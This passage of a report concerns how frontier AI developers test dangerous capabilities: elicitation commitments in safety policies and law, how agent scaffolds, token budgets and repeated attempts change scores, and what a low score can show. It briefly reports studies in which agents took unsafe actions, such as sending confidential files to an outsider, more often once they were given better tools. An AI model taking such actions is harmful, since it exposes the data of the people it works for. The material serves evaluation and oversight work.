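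Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no comparable elicitation standard in its main text or appendices. The closest passage is a promise to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk".

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, its policy requires the report to include the capability evaluations, their results and the company's reasoning about the risk that remains after safeguards. The policy doesn't require the report to describe the scaffold, tools, token budget or number of attempts. Anthropic says this is because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like.

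The thresholds in version 3.4 still give some idea of how strong a setup should be. The one for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Testing the model with a weaker setup than such a team could build would reveal little about what the team could do with it. But readers have to infer this from the threshold, whereas version 2.2 stated it explicitly. Under version 2.2, an outsider could also ask whether Anthropic had tested a version without safety training, and Anthropic would have broken its promise if it had not.

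Outside reviewers could make up for part of this loss. They receive a version of the Risk Report with almost no redactions, comment publicly on the quality of the analysis and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. But a full review is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

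In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But Anthropic had already admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and it responded by tracking the gaps more carefully. That suggests it could have kept a specific elicitation standard and reported where it fell short.

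Anthropic still has an elicitation standard to meet because, as a signatory of the Code, it has committed to Appendix 3.2, including the duty to match the elicitation capabilities of misuse actors. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under California law and other regulations.

### What California's law adds

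California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using its models internally.

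None of these provisions mentions elicitation, scaffolds, tools or compute budgets, so a developer could publish a reassuring summary of a cyber test without saying which scaffold it had used. METR's chapter on elicitation cites Appendix 3.2 of the Code as relevant guidance but doesn't cite any part of SB 53.

The law affects elicitation mainly by making a developer's own promises enforceable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their most specific promises out of their frameworks.

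OpenAI's promises are now spread over two documents. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU. In it, the company promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and repeats that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, but doesn't mention the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds or a model version that almost never refuses. Its promises about those remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach and which includes practices that go beyond the law.

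If OpenAI used a second-rate scaffold in a cyber test, it would break its promise in the Preparedness Framework, but it would less clearly violate the document that California enforces. A regulator could argue that a test with a second-rate scaffold is not a state-of-the-art evaluation, and could point to OpenAI's statement that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. OpenAI may have just wanted a short document for regulators, so its use of two documents doesn't show that it was trying to avoid liability.

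In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. Ruling this out depends on a strong test setup, for which the framework sets no standard. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This more cautious approach gives some protection against under-elicitation, as long as the testers recognise that their setup may be too weak.

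Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They found that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from missing commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

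The scores involve judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that the standard is demanding for such a young industry. They assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic's score, the highest of the twelve, predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### What the system cards disclosed

Many developers release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing and the capability evaluations for each risk category it tracks. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise doesn't specifically cover the scaffold, token budget or number of attempts.

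The Future of Life Institute compared developers' reports with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The table shows which parts of the test setup the institute found in the reports, regardless of the model's score. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Not listed" means the institute's summary doesn't include the item.

| Model | Tools | Scaffold | Token or time budget | Attempts | Helpful-only version |
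|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Cyber and CBRN tests | Cyber and CBRN tests | Flexible token limits in cyber tests | Five in a virology test | CBRN tests |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Cyber tests | Yes, but tests not specified | Not listed | Twelve in cyber tests | Yes, but tests not specified |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Cyber tests | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | 45 minutes or 2 hours per run in AI research tests | 10 to 50 in cyber tests, 50 in deception tests | Not listed |
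| Llama 4 (Meta) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba Cloud) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

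Google's figures for its AI research tests show why it is useful to report the number and length of runs. Google reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so a reader can tell that Google compared many short attempts with fewer long ones at roughly the same total time. Without these figures, a reader couldn't tell whether a difference between the two scores came from the length of the runs or from a larger total budget.

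The number of attempts also affects comparisons between developers, because pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, rises with k. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its pass@k is about 41% with five attempts and 72% with twelve. A reader who knows k can roughly adjust for this.

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI mentioned using helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but did not specify which evaluations used them. If the model did badly on a question about growing a virus, a reader could not tell whether it lacked the knowledge or had refused to answer. Anthropic was more specific. It linked its helpful-only versions to CBRN tests and described a cyber scaffold that reset the model and automatically summarised its earlier work. But it described the token limits as "flexible", so a reader could not tell how many tokens the model had.

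The five blank rows are harder to interpret, because a developer may have used tools and a good scaffold without writing about them. Meta had promised to prepare its models with attackers' tools and scaffolds in mind, and it may have done so for Llama 4, but outsiders could not check this from what it published. xAI had made no promise about elicitation in its framework and described no elicitation for Grok 4.

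Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the three models at the top of the table, so the comparison shows what developers reported in late 2025 and may not reflect their newest system cards. Even if its system card gives few details, xAI must describe its elicitation to the AI Office in its Model Reports under the Code. The AI Office may have to request the same details from Meta directly.

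## How much does the agent scaffold change the result?

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model can leave a test score almost unchanged or raise it by 60 percentage points. On coding tasks that a model can do entirely from a command line, competent scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other. The large differences appear when a scaffold lacks information or tools the task requires, or connects the model to them badly. A provider that gets a low score has to find out whether its scaffold has one of these problems.

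### What each part contributes

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The parts that most directly affect a test score are the prompt, the tools, the memory, any planning or checking steps, and helper agents. Designs vary widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and can start helper agents. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold of about 100 lines, gives the model one command-line tool and keeps the whole history without summarising it.

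Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, measured what several of these parts add. They started with a scaffold that had only a command line and had an AI agent improve it over ten rounds. In each round, the agent read analyses of earlier attempts, edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks the edits would fix. With GPT-5.4 as the model throughout, the success rate on the 89 command-line problems in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then put one finished part at a time into the original scaffold.

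| Part added | What it contained | Change in points | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Twelve lessons about tricky cases | +5.6 | Needless rechecking on easy tasks |
| Tools | A command line that also shows hints from nearby files | +3.3 | A built-in guard ended some hard tasks too early |
| Self-check | A forced check before the agent finishes | +2.2 | Extra turns on hard tasks |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | −2.3 | The rules depended on the other parts |
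| All four | | +7.3 | Several parts triggered the same checks |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but all four parts together raised the score by only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the scaffold with memory alone solved 63.3% and the full scaffold 53.3%, so adding parts can lower a score. The smaller effects are uncertain, because two points on this benchmark is about two tasks. The lessons stored in memory also came from attempts at the same 89 tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved the full scaffold to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original scaffold.

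Tools help only if the scaffold connects the model to them properly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The interface to the model can also matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the industry-standard one.

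Memory and context management matter most when a run exceeds the model's context window, as happened in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Liu and Han cite a case in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of only 20,000 tokens. On short tasks, the same software may have no effect.

A plan can keep an agent on task, but the agent may also keep following it when it should change its approach. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A separate checking role may help an agent recover from errors. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that on harder questions, agents with a planner, an actor and a rater recovered in 57% of the runs in which a tool had returned an error,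 compared with 38% for agents using a plain loop. The experiment doesn't show whether the rater caused the difference.

Each scaffold also tends to fail in its own way. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Agents in Goose tended to stop when they got stuck. Agents in OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns were similar for both models, so a tester who sees many timeouts should suspect the scaffold before the model.

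### Tasks for which a plain loop is enough

The idea that elaborate scaffolding adds little to a well-trained model goes back at least to 2024, when METR tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 195 tasks included programming, fixing servers, simple hacking puzzles and questions that required web research. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and about 30% after two rounds of that training. METR then added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on human ratings to choose the best of eight candidate actions at every step. These changes raised the score by another 8 percentage points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

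Two ready-made scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase an agent's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. But it warned that there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks, since they may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do.

METR's 2026 study supports the same conclusion with much stronger models. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Using Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain agent loop. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%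 of samples.

These results may understate what the two products can do, because their makers designed them for users who check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

Liu and Han have the best evidence on ordinary coding, because they also measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, the three scaffolds' average scores were within 1.5 points of one another. At the median, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5, the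 strongest of the seven, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Mini-SWE-agent's result is striking for such a small program. Barbaste and colleagues had also noted that its reported scores were in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, but those scores came from different models and dates. Liu and Han used the same model throughout their comparison.

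They did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't continue answers that the output limit had cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds on the same benchmark of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and considers the choice of scaffold the biggest influence on an agent's score. Some of that spread may be noise, since ten runs of an unchanged setup on this benchmark differed by up to 6 points in one study that Liu and Han cite.

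The scaffold may affect token use more than the success rate. In Vats and Golev's experiment, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. A scaffold that uses many tokens may do well in a test with no token limit but badly under a fixed budget.

### Tasks for which the scaffold hides the model's ability

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, found a much larger effect on office work. They built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, and tested six models in a scaffold called OpenClaw. They then added "skills", which are files that explain each service's commands, and a prompt with ten rules, such as to process every item and not just the first few. The models completed between 0% and 8% of the tasks without these additions, and between 39% and 63%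 with both.

The models had lacked information. Many of the runs without the additions ended within three steps, and the agents made over a thousand errors by inventing commands. With the additions, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0%, which would have looked like complete inability, to 63%, the highest score of the six. Without the additions, Codex and Claude Code did better than OpenClaw, probably because their built-in tool descriptions supplied some of the missing information. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 30% in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw. With both additions, the differences between the scaffolds shrank to 6 points or less.

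Two of the stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached roughly 55–60% with either addition alone. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained from each and did best with both. Lin and colleagues found that a system prompt alone lowered the score, but their agent was already solving 70% of its tasks and had less to gain from extra instructions. Li and colleagues refined their additions on the test tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

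A similar jump occurred on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 33% in a general-purpose scaffold and 42% in one built for the benchmark, while the page *Claude Code* lists it at 78%. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the organisers declared the benchmark solved after also correcting some grading errors. Yet METR had found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop with the same model. The gap on CORE-Bench may therefore be due more to weaknesses in the older scaffolds than to anything special in Claude Code.

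Starace tested whether more capable models need less help from a scaffold. He ran five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked in a plain ReAct loop, in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, and in one that wrote a full plan before acting. He preregistered the prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

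On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. Opus answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the three-role scaffold of planner, actor and rater. The three-role scaffold gave no clear advantage to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

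The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a written plan may have partly replaced the reasoning the models would normally do. The experiment shows that a strong model can still depend on its scaffold, but the effect could be quite different in size with reasoning on.

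The studies suggest that a plain loop is enough when the model can find what it needs from the command line, knows that kind of work from training and can finish within its context window. Fixing a bug in a software project usually meets all three conditions. A test with a plain loop can miss nearly all of a model's ability when the task depends on unfamiliar commands, a tool the scaffold lacks or a history too long for the context window. A better model may guess more of the missing information, but it can also fail completely, as Opus 4.6 did when it scored 0%.

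None of these experiments was designed to measure dangerous capabilities. A self-contained hacking puzzle resembles the coding tasks, so a plain loop would probably do fairly well on it. A task using specialised laboratory software is closer to the office tasks, so a low score from an agent without the software's documentation would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Effects on measured safety

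A scaffold can also change how safely a model appears to behave. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored about 60,000 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, suitable refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among several helper calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

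Some scores rose sharply and others fell sharply, which the average does not show. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. One likely cause is that the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the helpers were answering a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from how safety was measured rather than from a change in the model's tendencies.

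The agents in ClawsBench became more capable of harm as they became better at their tasks. Adding the skills and guiding prompt to OpenClaw raised the share of safety tests with an unsafe action, such as sending confidential files to an outsider, from 0–4% to 7–23%. Where Li and colleagues could separate the two, the skills raised this share and the prompt partly offset the increase. A provider that tested only the bare scaffold could have mistaken the agents' inability to do the tasks for caution.

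Scaffolds can also affect refusals, which matters for capability scores. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after it saw a warning that authentication was disabled, but it continued after seeing the same warning in Codex. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues more generally that a model's answers about a hypothetical situation are poor evidence of what an agent would do in it. The agent has to pick out the relevant facts from emails, files and messages, and its output leads to real actions.

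### What a provider can infer from a low score

Suppose Larkfield's model L4 does badly in a plain loop. The experiments give Larkfield good reason to try the following before it treats the score as evidence that L4 lacks the ability:

- Check the connection between the model, the scaffold and the test. Bad adapters, cut-off answers and unsuitable interfaces caused some of the largest differences, and a tester can often find them by reading failed runs.
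- Give the model the documentation and tools that a competent user would have, including instructions for any unfamiliar software.
- Add context compaction or another form of memory if runs approach the limit of the context window.
- Run at least one scaffold with a different structure, such as a planner and a rater, especially on long tasks. A polished commercial product is worth trying, but it may not beat a plain loop.

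Larkfield should test the scaffold's parts separately as well as together, since Lin and colleagues' full scaffold did worse on hard tasks than memory alone. It doesn't have to build every proposed helper-agent design, because there is only weak evidence that elaborate designs add much on self-contained coding tasks.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed Holistic Agent Leaderboard results for 18 models. They recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best score when the goal is to find a model's maximum ability. This suits a dangerous capability test, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result a little. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the three will on average be about 1.3 points too high. Larkfield can correct for this by running the best-scoring scaffold again.

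Repeated runs also matter if Larkfield wants to show that its own harness is equivalent to a popular one, as the Code allows. According to Liu and Han, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of equivalence.

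A scaffold's gains with one model don't reliably predict its gains with another. Lin and colleagues tuned a scaffold for GPT-5.4 at one reasoning level, where it raised the model's score by 7.3 points. It added only 2.3 points when they changed the reasoning level, but 5.1 to 10.1 points for three models from other developers, without further tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a specialised research scaffold on GAIA improved some models' results and worsened others'. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points in another.

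If a scaffold added ten points to the score of Larkfield's previous model, the company has a good reason to try it on L4. But it can't just add ten points to L4's score, or assume that a scaffold that didn't help the old model won't help L4.

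## How many tokens and attempts should a test allow?

A test should allow enough tokens that a larger budget would barely change the result, and enough attempts to catch occasional successes. For recent models on hard cyber tasks, that can mean tens of millions of tokens per attempt, while on one medical benchmark, models stop improving within 16,000 tokens. The Code doesn't specify numbers, so testers have to find the right budget for each kind of task by experiment.

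### Four ways to spend a budget

In the locked-archive puzzle described earlier, an agent has to find an encoded password in a log file. More computing power could help it in four ways:

- The model could reason for longer before each command.
- The run could last longer, which gives the agent time to recover if its first script fails.
- The agent could submit a second answer if the first one is wrong.
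- Testers could start the agent again from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts.

A generous limit on one of these doesn't make up for a tight limit on another. An agent with 50 million tokens but only one submission has to stop at its first wrong answer, however many tokens it has left.

Very long runs also need context compaction, because without it a run ends when the history fills the context window. Suppose an agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The window is full after 100 calls. The model rereads the whole history at every call, and all of that counts towards the token budget, so by then it has used about 10 million tokens. Without compaction, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens would change nothing.

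### Results on cyber tasks

Larger budgets used to make little difference in cyber tests, because models lost track of their work or got stuck early. That changed with models released around November 2025, according to AISI's March 2026 report *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The report covers experiments by AISI, which gave each run up to 50 million tokens, with compaction, and by Irregular, an AI security company, which allowed up to 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

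Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Going from 2 million to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while going from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million for the same gain.

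Single runs were still cheap. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive because it covers many tasks and each needs several runs. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

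Long attacks need even larger budgets. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an agent must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%.

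Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at that limit. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have scored zero, and readers could not have told which models were close to completing the attack.

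### Results on time horizons

The budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, at an 80% success rate, the best models had a horizon on its shorter cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

The difference is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person an hour typically took an agent millions of tokens, and tasks that take a week would need billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the horizon.

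Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimated that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with a smaller budget. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

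AISI still uses the small budget because a constant limit makes models from different years comparable, and because without one, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the limit, and all six every time without it. The longest task in the collection at the time was 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation.

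A low limit can therefore be sensible for tracking a trend, but it is a bad choice for a provider that wants to know what its model could do in an attack. Horizons from different organisations are also hard to compare, because the token budgets and success rates behind them can differ. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an estimate by Lyptus Research of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, based on two million tokens and a 50% success rate.

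### Results on other tasks

In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger budgets help as much outside cyber security. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with context compaction and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if the agent kept submitting the same answer. The researchers also included earlier results from AISI's cyber puzzles and The Last Ones, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

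The table shows average gains in percentage points on the five main benchmarks. The gain from a larger budget is measured from the top of the range that published tests usually allow. The last column compares ten short attempts with one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. The gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Larger budget | Repeated submissions | Ten attempts instead of one |
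|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

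The usual budgets for mathematics and expert questions were too small, although the gains from larger budgets varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because some published tests already allow many tokens. A tester at the low end of the usual range would still considerably underestimate what models can do, since AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

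HealthBench is the main exception, as all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A model writing medical advice has no such check. However, McFadyen and colleagues used a single plain scaffold with no tools for these questions, so scores might have kept rising with more tokens in a better setup.

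They also measured the effect of feedback. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16 with feedback and 13 without on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, but on TerminalBench it let agents achieve most of the gain from resubmission within 5 submissions instead of 14.

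Whether a dangerous capability test should give the agent feedback depends on whether a real attacker would get it. Someone breaking into a server finds out at once whether a password works, so a test that withholds this feedback would be unrealistically hard. But an answer key for questions about growing a virus would give the agent help that most attackers lack.

Splitting a budget among many short attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. Ten attempts overtook one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but needed at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a different pattern on open-ended problems, where agents improved quickly at first but eventually fell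 behind independent samples that used the same number of tokens. A tester who doesn't know which pattern applies has to try both one long attempt and many short ones.

One model can also achieve much more than another with the same number of tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design the layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. A budget that was ample for a provider's previous model may therefore be too small or too large for its next one.

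Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, shows how far a model can get when the budget suits the size of the task. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks stop a run at $1 to $10. At a steady rate of spending, a $10 limit would have ended this run after about half an hour.

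A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The current leaderboard allows three attempts per task, each with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI explains that the conditions favour long runs because the scaffold compacts the history and the agent can check its code against some of the tests at any time. The original programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI found successes on programs that passed its check for memorisation, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

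McFadyen and colleagues also checked 61 published descriptions of tests on their seven benchmarks and found that 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

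A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A 95% failure rate may therefore offer little reassurance if an attacker can try again.

The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, as METR notes in a review of ways to measure agents. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200 on average. Someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must budget for 59 attempts, or $590. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one collection of benchmarks has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold per year, though the rate varies greatly with the score. At that rate, the $200 success would cost less than $3 a year later.

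Testers often see no successes and have to decide which success rates that rules out. If a model has a success rate of p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence. The table assumes $10 per run.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Cost |
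|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 59 | 5% | $590 |
| 299 | 1% | $2,990 |

Five failed runs, a common number in the tests described above, are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a particular task. A model with a 45% success rate would fail all five runs about one time in twenty. The evidence is stronger if similar tasks also produce only failures, but a provider can't conclude from five failures on one critical task that the risk is negligible.

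Testers can't always run enough attempts to rule out success by a well-funded attacker. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, contrast safety tests that usually cost less than $100 with a state that could easily spend $10 million on running a model. At $10 per attempt, that would buy a million attempts, enough to make a success almost certain even if only one attempt in 100,000 worked. To rule out such a low success rate at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a success. For such attackers, testers have to extrapolate from smaller budgets or look at how close the failed runs came.

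### When attempts are not independent

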